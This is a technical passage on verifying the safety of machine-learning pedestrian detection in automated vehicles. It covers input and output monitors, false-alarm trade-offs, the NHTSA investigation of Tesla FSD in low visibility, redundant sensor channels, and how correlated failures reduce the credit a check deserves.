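Suppose the invented vehicle's monitor wrongly rejects 1% of the encounters in dry daylight, or 8,000 of the million encounters. The detector would have failed in an average of 0.8 of these. These false alarms make the vehicle give up 10,000 encounters for each hazardous miss avoided, compared with 200 for correct alarms.

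The time between encounters matters more, since the monitor runs then too. If it gives a verdict every second and one in 1,000 is a false alarm, the vehicle has 3.6 false alarms an hour. If each one makes the vehicle crawl for a minute, it crawls needlessly 6% of the time. The developers could require three alarms in a row, which would remove isolated false alarms but delay every justified alarm by two seconds.

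Rare conditions make the problem worse. If fog is present during 0.1% of driving time, and a monitor catches 98% of it with one false alarm per 1,000 verdicts, about half of the alarms will be false. A person who has to respond to every alarm will soon distrust the monitor. Developers are then under pressure to raise the threshold or make the alarm less obtrusive, and either change can make more real fog go unnoticed.

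### What the vehicle does after an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the vehicle reaches a safer state before the next pedestrian steps out. The possible responses take very different amounts of time. The table assumes that the invented vehicle is travelling at 30 km/h when heavy rain begins, brakes gently at 2 m/s², and meets such rain once every 10 hours. The detector fails in 1 of 200 encounters until the vehicle has finished reacting.

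| Reaction | Time | Distance | Hazardous misses per hour of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to 10 km/h | 2.8 s | 15 m | 7.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Stop in the lane | 4.2 s | 17 m | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Hand over to a person | 10 s | 83 m | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Drive to a safe place to stop | 2 min | 1 km | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The limit for all driving is 10⁻⁵ per hour. The first two figures are somewhat pessimistic, because a vehicle that is already braking needs less distance to stop. The rain sensor may need 15 seconds to raise the alarm, and this delay can add another 4.2 × 10⁻⁶, or 42% of the limit. Shortening the averaging period would help more than choosing between slowing down and stopping.

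UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, normally gives a driver ten seconds to respond before the vehicle begins to stop by itself. During that time, the detector has to keep working and someone has to be awake in the driver's seat. A driverless shuttle has nobody to hand over to. Stopping in the lane is quick, but it blocks traffic and risks a collision from behind.

The invented vehicle's best reaction is probably to slow to 10 km/h at once and then continue to a safe place, provided engineers have tested it at that speed in heavy rain.

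### A monitor that withholds braking

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built it so that they could publish a complete safety case for its neural network, and they did so in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2023). They deliberately kept its domain small, restricting it to a straight rural road in daylight and clear weather.

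A radar detects a possible collision. A neural network then uses camera images to decide whether the object is a pedestrian, and an autoencoder checks whether the object resembles the pedestrians in the training images. If the object doesn't resemble them, the system treats the network's answer as unreliable and does not brake. The researchers tested the autoencoder with simple shapes, such as spheres and cones, that don't appear in the training images.

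Withholding the brakes makes sense for driver assistance, because the driver is still responsible for braking and an emergency stop for a harmless object could cause a rear-end collision. The same arrangement would be dangerous in the hypothetical vehicle if it drives itself. A person in an unusual costume could trigger the monitor, and the vehicle would then fail to brake for someone its detector had correctly found. Such a vehicle should slow down for unfamiliar objects.

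The safety case argues that the network meets its requirements in the simulated domain. It is a useful, openly available example of how a restriction, a monitor and test evidence fit together. It offers little evidence about how well monitors work on real roads, because a sphere in a clean simulated image is far easier to recognise as unfamiliar than drizzle, dusk or a smeared lens.

### Tesla's warnings in reduced visibility

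A US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) has produced field evidence about an input monitor. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras and a supervising driver. Tesla began removing radar from its driver assistance in mid-2021 and introduced a "degradation detection system", which is meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024, after reports of four crashes in reduced visibility. It has since identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The conditions of concern include glare and airborne material, such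 as dust, that obscures the view. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

On 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash of the previous November, Tesla began developing an update to improve its monitor. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, so it would probably have made no difference in the other six.

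These crashes show that an alarm can come too late to count as a detection. A test that records only whether the monitor eventually responded would score a warning half a second before impact as a success. The crashes do not give a failure rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often the system warned drivers in time, or how far the cars drove in glare and dust without a crash. NHTSA also believes limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting.

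On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and added six more recent incidents for study. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* notes that an engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall.

The questions in NHTSA's letter *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026) would serve as a checklist for any input monitor. The agency asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscuring condition after it first comes into view, to issue an alert after recognising it, and to disengage after the alert. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise. For two versions of the monitor, it requests the numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives, along with the thresholds and the number of training examples with fog, glare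 and dust.

Two further questions from NHTSA concern the drawbacks of false alarms. The first is whether changes Tesla made to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility increased the number of misses. The second is why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. A quieter alert may annoy people less, but it is likely to make distracted drivers slower to take over.

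Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those on individual crashes and false braking. Answers about response times and alarm counts remained due on 12 August. As of early December 2026, the investigation was still open and had not led to a recall.

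## Checking outputs and limiting what they can cause

Of the 1,080 hazardous misses in the invented vehicle's million encounters, 80 happen in dry daylight, where an input monitor should not raise an alarm. To reduce them, engineers can check the detector's output while the vehicle is driving and limit what the rest of the vehicle does with a wrong output.

### Why false detections are easier to catch

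Software can test the position, size and speed of a false detection. When the detector misses a person, there is no output to test, so a check would have to search the whole scene for that person.

Burton's 2022 paper analyses a pedestrian detector's errors, their causes and possible countermeasures. The table lists the countermeasures that work while the vehicle is driving.

| Error | Cause | Run-time measure |
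|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Poor generalisation or unreliable scores | None |
| Missed object | Small changes in the image alter the output | Robustness certificates |
| Missed object | Poor generalisation | Comparison with other sensor data |
| False detection | Misleading correlations in the training data | Plausibility checks |
| False detection | Conditions differ from the training data | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |

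Robustness certificates, which prove that small changes to a sample image won't change the detector's output, don't help if the detector already misses the person in that image. Only the comparison with other sensors can reveal such a miss. Burton warns that there may be no effective run-time measure against missed objects, in which case developers have to reduce misses during training.

Burton also suggests tuning the detector to miss fewer people, accepting more false detections, and then filtering those out. But the filter must hardly ever delete a real person. If it deletes one pedestrian in 10,000, it adds a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per encounter, as much as the hypothetical detector already has in dry daylight.

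### What each check can catch

**Consistency over successive images.** At 10 images per second, someone walking at 1.5 m/s moves 15 cm between images. If the box around that person jumps 2 m instead, it would imply a speed of 72 km/h, so the tracker can treat the jump as an error. The tracker can also keep a person on its list for a few images after the boxes stop, because people don't vanish from an open road. These checks catch scattered errors but not long runs of misses, because if the detector never finds a person, each empty result is consistent with the one before.

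Software can check whether a detected object is physically plausible. Serban's *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty* gives the example of a drone at high altitude, where birds should not occur. The drone can reject a detected bird after checking its altimeter, a conventional and well-understood instrument. But some birds fly very high, so this rule could reject a real one. In a car, software can estimate a person's distance from the point where the detector's bounding box meets the road, then use that distance to calculate the person's height. A pedestrian 5 m tall is probably a picture on a billboard. But a rule that pedestrians never exceed 15 km/h would reject a real person on an electric scooter. A self-driving vehicle should therefore slow down for an implausible object instead of ignoring it. Plausibility checks can't find a person the detector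 has missed.

**Radar or lidar.** Radar and lidar can supply information missing from the camera image. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the company's robotaxis combine these sensors with cameras. Lidar measures three-dimensional shape with laser light, cameras provide colours and the text on signs, and radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. If the radar or lidar detects something solid where the camera's detector reports an empty road, the detector may have missed a person, or it may have correctly ignored a post or a metal cover. The benefit depends on how often both sensors miss the same people.

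A second network can process the same image and catch errors caused by the first network's particular training. Serban doubts that this adds much, because only neural networks recognise objects accurately enough, and algorithms built the same way have the same weaknesses. A simpler algorithm could still verify part of the result, such as whether the road surface ahead is clear.

### Diagnostic coverage

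Diagnostic coverage is the share of the function's hazardous errors that a check catches in time. Suppose testers collect recordings of 100 errors by the hypothetical detector that would each have kept the vehicle from braking in time. They replay the recordings with a consistency check switched on and count how many of the errors it catches in time.

| Error | Number | Caught in time | Caught too late | Not caught | Coverage |
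|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector finds the person, then loses them | 40 | 36 | 3 | 1 | 90% |
| Detector reports the person too far away | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 60% |
| Detector never finds the person | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| All | 100 | 42 | 5 | 53 | 42% |

Overall coverage depends on the mix of errors. If the testers had collected only cases where the detector found a person and then lost them, they would have reported 90% coverage. Burton therefore sets a separate coverage target for each class of error. The count should exclude errors that don't endanger anyone, because a check could catch thousands of them without making the vehicle safer.

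If a check has coverage c, it multiplies the failure probability by 1 − c. The hypothetical vehicle would need 95% coverage to reduce its failure probability in dry daylight from 10⁻⁴ to the target of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Coverage doesn't account for false alarms, so a check that kept the brakes on permanently would have 100% coverage.

### Enlarging the boxes

A detector can find a person but draw the box in the wrong place. If the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path, treats everything outside the box as free road, the vehicle may hit the part of the person that the box leaves out.

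Developers usually score a predicted box by its intersection over union (IoU), the area it shares with the true box divided by the total area the two cover. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) point out in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* that a higher IoU isn't always safer. A box slightly too small can score above 0.5 and leave part of the person uncovered, while one far too large can score below 0.5 and cover the whole person.

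The paper proposes a post-processor that enlarges every predicted bounding box before it reaches the planner. Developers measure how much each predicted box in the training images would have to grow to contain the true one, and use the largest factors they find. In the paper's example, the post-processor multiplies each box's width by 1.9 and height by 1.2.

Cheng and colleagues then used proof software to test the argument that the enlarged box always covers the pedestrian. They started with two premises: the enlargement is sufficient on all training images, and the network behaves on the road as it does on those images. To reach the conclusion, the proof also needed a rule of geometry (if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C) and the premise that every hand-drawn label contains the whole person. Annotators can easily violate that premise by leaving a foot outside the box. The premise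 about the road is even harder to justify, and the researchers call it extremely strong.

Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, replaced the measured factor with one for the worst case. Suppose the IoU is always at least α. In the worst case, the predicted box has the right height but covers only a share α of the true width l, starting from one edge. Half of its width is αl/2, and it has to reach (1 − α)l further on one side. Because the box grows equally in both directions from its centre, the factor is

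k = (αl/2 + (1 − α)l) ÷ (αl/2) = (2 − α)/α

For α = 0.5, k is 3. In images from a driving simulator, the factor needed for cars whose boxes had an IoU of at least 0.5 was at most 2.26 and averaged 1.08.

Tripling the width would make a car 2 m wide seem 6 m wide, which could block the lanes on both sides. The boxes need less enlargement if the planner keeps a fixed distance from each one. For a large car, whose diagonal can measure 7.43 m, a distance of 50 cm lowers the enlargement factor only from 3 to 2.87. Pedestrians are easier to cover because they are narrow. With an IoU of at least 0.5, no more than half of a person's width can lie outside the box, so 50 cm is enough for anyone up to 1 m wide.

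Detectors also tend to produce several overlapping boxes for one object, and standard software keeps only the box with the highest score. *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (2020) proposes using a single box that contains all of them, because there is no way to know which one is correct while the car is driving.

These methods start from a box the detector has drawn, so they can't help when it misses a person. Schuster and colleagues left missed objects to later research. Their guarantee also fails whenever the IoU drops below α, and only tests can show how often that happens.

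### A road classifier with limits around it

The function that receives an output can limit the harm a wrong output causes. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, by Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues, describes such a case, which Porsche and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS worked on. Microphones in the wheel arches record tyre noise, and a learned function classifies the road as "dry" or "not dry". Dry means there is nothing between the tyre and the road. The car's chassis control uses the result to adapt to the available grip, for example by adjusting the suspension or the spoiler.

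If the function outputs "not dry" on a dry road, the car is only more cautious than necessary. If it outputs "dry" on a wet road, the chassis control may rely on grip that the tyres don't have. In earlier versions, limits in the chassis control kept the effect of this error small. The hazard analysis under ISO 26262 therefore rated the classifier QM (quality management), which is below ASIL A and requires no special safety measures.

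The limits also reduced the benefit of the classifier, so the developers studied the effect of relaxing them. With looser limits, the same wrong output could do more harm, so the classifier had to meet a new ASIL B requirement that it must not output "dry" when the road is not dry. The developers then had to justify trusting the classifier itself.

They chose a simple learning method instead of a neural network. During training, it forms a prototype of dry-road noise, which is a typical set of sound features. In the car, it adjusts this prototype to the current conditions and outputs "dry" only if the measured sound is close enough to it. Any other sound counts as "not dry", which is also the default when predictions conflict. The function combines samples from several microphones over several time steps before it outputs "dry", so a brief disturbance at one wheel, such as loose gravel, has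 little influence. Combining samples helps less when something affects every microphone, such as a road surface missing from the training data.

Engineers could inspect the prototypes and confirm that they matched known properties of dry and wet roads. They also found that small changes in the sound could not cause sudden jumps in the output, as they can in a neural network. However, the adjustment sometimes moved the dry prototype towards the sound of wet roads, which made the dangerous error more likely. The team proposed adding run-time estimates of uncertainty and a monitor for unfamiliar sounds.

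There are too many combinations of tyre, road surface and the medium that carries the sound to test them all. The engineers used expert judgement to narrow them down, for example by testing only the smallest and largest tyres, and checked those judgements by driving on test tracks and public roads. They could not settle what statistical performance the classifier has to reach or how much testing is enough, and neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 answers these questions. Burton and colleagues report no error rate and recommend an outside review. The case is a good model for designing such a function, but it can't show how often this one outputs "dry" on a wet road.

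A pedestrian detector has no equally convenient default. A car can keep its chassis set for a wet road throughout a drive, but it would stop repeatedly if it treated every uncertain detection as a pedestrian.

### Acting on an uncertainty estimate

Instead of always assuming the worst, the receiving function can adjust its caution to the uncertainty of each output. Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, describe four ways to do this:

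- An uncertainty supervisor receives one value and its uncertainty. If the uncertainty exceeds a fixed limit, it replaces the value with the worst case.
- An adaptive uncertainty supervisor does the same with a limit that depends on the situation. It could allow more uncertainty at low speed, when a collision would be less severe.
- A safety margin selector receives the uncertainty of every possible value and selects one that is cautious enough to meet a fixed limit.
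- An adaptive safety margin selector combines this choice with a limit that depends on the situation.

The researchers simulated platooning, in which one vehicle closely follows another, at 60 to 80 km/h. The follower has to keep a distance of

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ (2b_F) − v² ÷ (2b_L)

where v is the speed of both vehicles, ρ the follower's reaction time and a its greatest acceleration during that time. b_F is the follower's braking deceleration and b_L the hardest braking of which the leader is capable. A learned function estimates the friction under the leader's tyres, which limits b_L. An estimate that is too low is dangerous, because the leader can then stop in a shorter distance than the follower allows for. The table gives the average distance the follower has to keep.

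| Method | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Always assume the highest friction | 14.67 m | 33.35 m |
| Estimate with one fixed uncertainty | 13.73 m | 32.41 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.65 m | 31.33 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.31 m | 30.99 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.64 m | 29.32 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.36 m | 29.04 m |

The best method saves 4.3 m at either reaction time, which is 29% of the shorter distance and 13% of the longer one. Switching from a supervisor to a selector saves about 2 m, while adapting the limit saves only about 0.3 m.

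These savings depend on the assumptions in the simulation. The limit on uncertainty was 10⁻⁵ with a supervising driver and 10⁻⁶ without one. Groß and colleagues assumed that errors in the friction estimate follow a normal distribution, cut off at the physical limits. Real errors that occur once in a million estimates could be much larger than this distribution predicts, and checking this would take a huge amount of data. With a less accurate estimator on a road with good grip, the methods were no better than assuming the worst. The researchers also left open how to treat uncertainties that depend on each other, from one moment to the next or between several learned functions.

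Adaptive limits can also be misused. ISO 26262 warns against dividing driving into situations so narrow that the safety level of each one drops inappropriately.

The hypothetical vehicle could use a safety margin selector for the distance to a person. If the detector reports 12 m, but the chance that the person is closer than 10.5 m is just within the allowed limit, the planner would use 10.5 m. The selector can't help if the detector misses the person.

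### Safety layers around large driving networks

Some newer driving systems use large networks that detect objects and also propose a path for the vehicle. A separate checker can test the path and veto it if it is unsafe. Serban compares this arrangement to a thinker who may have unsafe ideas and a doer who carries out only safe versions of them.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that combines camera, lidar and radar data and generates trajectories, which are paths with timing. A separate onboard layer verifies the trajectories. The parts of the model exchange learned numerical codes that people can't readily interpret, but the model also outputs explicit objects and road elements. These explicit outputs make verification possible, because software can calculate whether a trajectory crosses a listed object.

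In August 2026, Waymo described the layer as a separate AI-based system that checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single end-to-end system adds risk because even the best models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate. Waymo has an interest in this argument because its competitors use such systems, but the same concern has led other suppliers to add a second layer.

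NVIDIA, which supplies chips and driving software, also uses two sets of software. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, whose driver must still supervise, an end-to-end network handles the main driving task while a classical safety stack runs in parallel. For its wider product range, which extends to driverless vehicles, NVIDIA pairs a network called Alpamayo with a safety-certified stack for perception and planning. It describes its guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions designed to stay within defined bounds. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also lists independent safety checks on Alpamayo.

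A path checker can catch a turn that is too sharp for the speed, a path through a red light or one that crosses a known object. But if it relies on the main network's list of objects, it will approve a path through a pedestrian the network missed. A stack with its own perception, such as NVIDIA's, might detect that person. Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but in its 2025 description the main model produces both the trajectories and signals used to validate them, so some errors could affect both.

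The two companies' checkers also differ in simplicity. Engineers can analyse fixed rules more thoroughly than a checker with learned parts, but fixed rules may handle unusual traffic badly. In these documents, neither company reports its safety layer's diagnostic coverage or how often the layer vetoes a safe path. The documents show that the industry uses such layers, but not how much risk the layers remove.

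### When channels disagree

A vehicle with several channels (separate sets of sensors or software) needs a rule for cases where only some of them detect a person. Suppose each channel misses 1% of people, wrongly reports a person in 1% of empty scenes, and makes its errors independently of the others.

| Rule for braking | People missed | False alarms in empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1% | 1% |
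| Either of two channels detects a person | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two channels detect a person | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three channels detect a person | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two channels, engineers can reduce misses by acting when either one responds, or reduce false alarms by requiring both to respond, but the other error then nearly doubles. SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking system, requires both its radar and its camera network to respond, which suits driver assistance but not a driverless vehicle. A third channel reduces both errors but costs more.

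Voting works for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to brake, but three systems may produce three different paths, leaving no majority. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, therefore uses an arrangement called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The primary system produces a result, such as the position of the lane, and the guardian checks whether it is valid. If it isn't, the vehicle uses the fallback system's result. For braking, this is the same as a two-out-of-three vote. If the camera is the primary, the radar the guardian and the lidar the fallback, the vehicle uses the lidar's result whenever the camera and radar disagree.

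According to a theorem that Mobileye presented in 2024, if each of three systems fails with a probability of at most ε and the failures are independent, the combined failure probability is of the order of ε². The result can be wrong only if at least two of the systems fail, and there are three possible pairs, so the probability is at most 3ε². For ε = 10⁻³, that bound is 3 in a million. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond" / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* reports that Mobileye intends this redundancy for rare errors that nobody can predict or reproduce. Independence is a strong assumption for such errors, because nobody knows their causes.

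The choice of rule also affects people outside the vehicle's path. Suppose a car follows the hypothetical vehicle at 30 km/h, one second behind. If the vehicle makes an emergency stop for a person who isn't there, and both cars brake equally hard, the car behind will hit it if its driver takes more than a second to react. If the vehicle brakes at only 2 m/s², the driver behind can avoid a collision by braking at 6 m/s², even after taking two seconds to react.

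The vehicle could brake gently when one channel detects a person and hard when a second one confirms it. This makes most false alarms harmless, but it's too slow for someone who steps out 10 m ahead, because stopping gently from 30 km/h takes 17 m. At such short range, the vehicle should brake hard even if only one channel detects a person. The manufacturer then has to accept some needless emergency stops and set a separate limit on how often they happen.

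### A lower speed as a second chance

A lower speed gives the vehicle more time to detect a person. Suppose the invented vehicle has a radar check, and its manufacturer also lowers its top speed from 30 to 20 km/h. With the EU's braking values, its stopping distance falls from 7.85 m to 3.94 m. If someone is standing 10 m ahead, the vehicle can travel for another 1.1 seconds before it has to brake, compared with 0.26 seconds at the higher speed. The camera therefore delivers ten images before braking has to start, instead of two.

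The extra images help if the person was briefly hidden or blurred, but not if both sensors miss the person at every distance. If the lower speed recovers 70% of the misses left after the radar check, the other 30% must not exceed the target of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter, so the radar check may leave at most 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ misses per encounter. It then has to catch 83% of the detector's misses in dry daylight, instead of the 95% it would need to catch without the lower speed. Including the encounters at night or in heavy rain that the input monitor lets through, it has to catch 87%, provided both measures work as well there as in dry daylight.

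Engineers must measure the 70% on people whom both the detector and the radar check missed. Measuring it on all the detector's misses would probably give too high a figure, because those include easier cases that the radar check catches.

Unlike the other measures, a permanent speed limit causes no false alarms, because nothing has to trigger it. It also makes the remaining collisions less severe, since a vehicle at 20 km/h has less than half the kinetic energy it has at 30 km/h. However, stretches the vehicle used to drive at 30 km/h take 50% longer.

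## How much credit a check deserves

A radar that misses 1% of the people in front of the car will also miss 1% of those the camera's detector misses, if the two fail for unrelated reasons. Usually they share some reasons for failing, and the radar then misses more than 1% of those people.

### Multiplying failure probabilities

Let p₁ be the probability that the function fails in an encounter and p₂ the probability that the check fails. The definition of conditional probability gives

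P(both fail) = p₁ × P(check fails | function failed)

If the failures are independent, knowing that the function failed does not change the odds for the check. The second factor is then simply p₂, and engineers may multiply p₁ by p₂. If the failures are dependent, the product is wrong by an amount called the covariance. To see this, let X₁ be 1 when the function fails and 0 otherwise, and let X₂ do the same for the check. X₁ × X₂ is 1 only when both fail, so its average is P(both fail). The covariance is the average of this product minus the product of the two averages, which means that

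P(both fail) = p₁ × p₂ + Cov(X₁, X₂)

The hypothetical vehicle's camera-based detector fails in 1.24 × 10⁻⁴ of the encounters it attempts, including those at night or in heavy rain that the input monitor lets through. Suppose the vehicle's radar misses the pedestrian in 1% of all encounters. If the failures were independent, both would fail in 1.24 × 10⁻⁶ of encounters, or about 12 in 10 million. That is about a quarter of the target, which allows 5 × 10⁻⁶, or 50 hazardous misses in 10 million encounters. But if the radar misses 10% of the pedestrians the detector misses, both fail in 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters, or 124 in 10 million, which is about 2.5 times the target.

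The radar therefore deserves credit for 90% diagnostic coverage. Although its misses are not independent of the camera's, it still prevents nine out of ten hazardous misses. To meet the target without any other measure, it would have to catch 96% of the people the camera misses. This calculation does not use the radar's 1% miss rate over all encounters.

The covariance in the example is 1.12 × 10⁻⁵. Statisticians often rescale covariance to a correlation coefficient between −1 and 1, which here is only 0.01. That correlation makes the joint failure ten times as likely as it would be if the two failures were independent, though most people would call it negligible. Even if the radar missed everyone the camera missed, the coefficient would be only 0.11, because the radar also misses many people whom the camera finds. For rare failures, the conditional miss rate is much easier to interpret.

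### Shared causes

Two channels can fail together even if they share no parts. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain this with older models of software in which some demands are harder than others. If one channel fails, the demand was probably hard, so the other channel is more likely to fail too.

The invented figures for the radar could arise if 1% of encounters involve a small or partly hidden person and all the camera's misses happen in those encounters.

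| Encounters | Share | Camera misses | Radar misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small or partly hidden person | 1% | 1.24% | 10% | 0.124% |
| Anyone else | 99% | 0% | 0.91% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 0.0124% | 1% | 0.00124% |

The failures are independent within each of the first two rows, since 1.24% × 10% = 0.124%, but not over all encounters, because the same people are difficult for both sensors. Littlewood and Rushby write the joint failure probability as the product of the two channels' failure probabilities plus the covariance of their "difficulty functions", which give each channel's chance of failing on a particular demand. In the table, that covariance is again 1.12 × 10⁻⁵.

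Size and concealment are probably the most important reasons that different sensors miss the same pedestrian. A child fills few pixels and reflects little radar energy. A parked van hides a child behind it from the camera and the lidar, and often from the radar. A bulky costume may make a person look unusual in the camera image and move in a way the radar software does not classify as walking.

Weather affects some pairs of sensors more than others. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) tests driving networks with simulated fog, rain, snow, low sun and darkness. Only darkness leaves the lidar data unchanged. The simulated fog degrades the image and deletes lidar points depending on their distance. Researchers programmed these effects, so they illustrate the problem without measuring it. Rain and fog affect radar less, which is a good reason to pair it with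 a camera.

Learned channels can also share training data and labels. If the people who labelled the recordings overlooked pedestrians in deep shade, the camera network and the radar network may both learn to ignore them. The test set will probably have the same gap, so the joint misses will not show up in the results.

The computer, the clock and the power supply can also cause faults. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists software faults that freeze or delay data before the vehicle combines it, and calibration faults that shift the sensors' positions relative to each other while each sensor still appears healthy. Combining data from more sensors does not fix these faults, so the vehicle must diagnose them separately.

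Engineers can include dependent errors in their statistics. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes two models for several sensors. The binomial model assumes that the sensors err independently, while the beta-binomial model allows for dependence by letting their shared chance of error vary from scene to scene. The table applies the beta-binomial model to a two-out-of-three vote between channels that each miss 1% of people.

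| Correlation between channels | People the vote misses |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 0.29% |
| 0.5 | 0.84% |

At a correlation of 0.5, three channels are hardly better than one.

### How strongly networks' errors correlate

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measured how often neural networks make mistakes on the same inputs. The researchers trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or to sort small photographs into ten classes. The two networks in a pair had the same or different training images, architectures and methods of setting the starting weights, and the researchers ran every combination ten times.

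When all three were the same, the correlation between errors was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 for photographs. When all three differed, it was still 0.58 and 0.65. Almost all the reduction came from using different training images, and changing the architecture made hardly any difference. When all three differed, the networks misread about 10% of letters on average. The correlation of 0.58 implies that each also misread about 62% of the letters its partner got wrong.

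The researchers then penalised each network during training for giving the same wrong answer as its partner. A moderate penalty lowered the correlation to around 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy on letters by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. The strongest penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but cut the networks' average accuracy from over 91% to about 72%, so the lower correlation was of little use.

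Giving the networks different inputs worked better. The researchers imitated separate sensors by showing five networks the same three-dimensional digits from five angles, and the mean correlation was about 0.25. All five networks were wrong on roughly 3% of the digits, compared with about 0.1% expected for independent networks with the same individual accuracies.

Five views of a digit differ from one another much less than a camera image differs from a radar echo, and these networks made far more errors than a car could tolerate. Gottschalk and colleagues say that the results do not carry over directly to physically different sensors. The experiments show that different training images, architectures and starting weights are not enough to guarantee that networks fail independently. They also support using a different kind of sensor rather than adding a second network for the same camera.

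For real sensors, engineers need to compare results person by person. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares a camera detector with a lidar detector object by object and relates their disagreements to the objects' attributes. Such an analysis can show which people one sensor detects and the other misses. But counting disagreements leaves out the people both sensors miss, and the conditional miss rate depends on them. Testers have to find those people another way, such as by having human annotators label the scene from extra roadside cameras.

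### A monitor can lose value as the network improves

The conditional miss rate can also change when developers retrain the network, even if they don't change the check. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli showed this in the CARLA driving simulator in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). They saved a driving network at five stages of its training and tested each version on the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 trips with four levels of traffic and four random variations.

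Each version first drove without a monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed every drive with a conventional, lidar-based monitor that could brake during the last two seconds before a crash. The monitor's coverage was the share of crashes it prevented. The table compares the second and fifth versions.

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
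|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second when driving without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. The fifth version had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented anyway, and more of its remaining crashes were too difficult for the monitor to prevent. Applying the coverage measured on the second version to the fifth would have underestimated the crash rate, averaged over all traffic levels, by 39%.

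The simulated car was extremely unsafe, crashing at least once every four kilometres or so without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues therefore do not claim that such reversals are common in real cars, only that people making a safety argument must not assume they never happen. Under the replay method, the monitor also could not cause crashes by braking unnecessarily, as a real one could.

The hypothetical vehicle could have the same problem. Suppose its developers retrain the detector and halve its misses to 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, but the radar already caught everyone the detector newly detects. The radar now misses 20%, up from 10%, of the people the detector misses, so the joint failure probability is still 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ and the vehicle is no safer. Engineers therefore have to measure the radar's coverage again after every retraining.

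### Validating each channel separately

Independence would be valuable for testing as well as for safety. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two subsystems, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar, that each build a complete model of the surroundings and can drive a car alone. The company argues that tens of thousands of hours of data are enough to validate each subsystem, while a system that merges the sensor data before building its model would need hundreds of millions of hours after every software update.

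*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) calculates that if two independent subsystems each fail once in 10⁴ hours on average, they fail together once in 10⁸ hours. This treats an hour as a single trial. The same calculation in minutes gives 6 × 10⁹ hours, because both failures then have to fall within the same minute. A proper calculation has to include how long each failure lasts. For short, independent failures, 10⁸ hours is pessimistic, so the choice of unit does not invalidate the claim, but dependence between the failures could.

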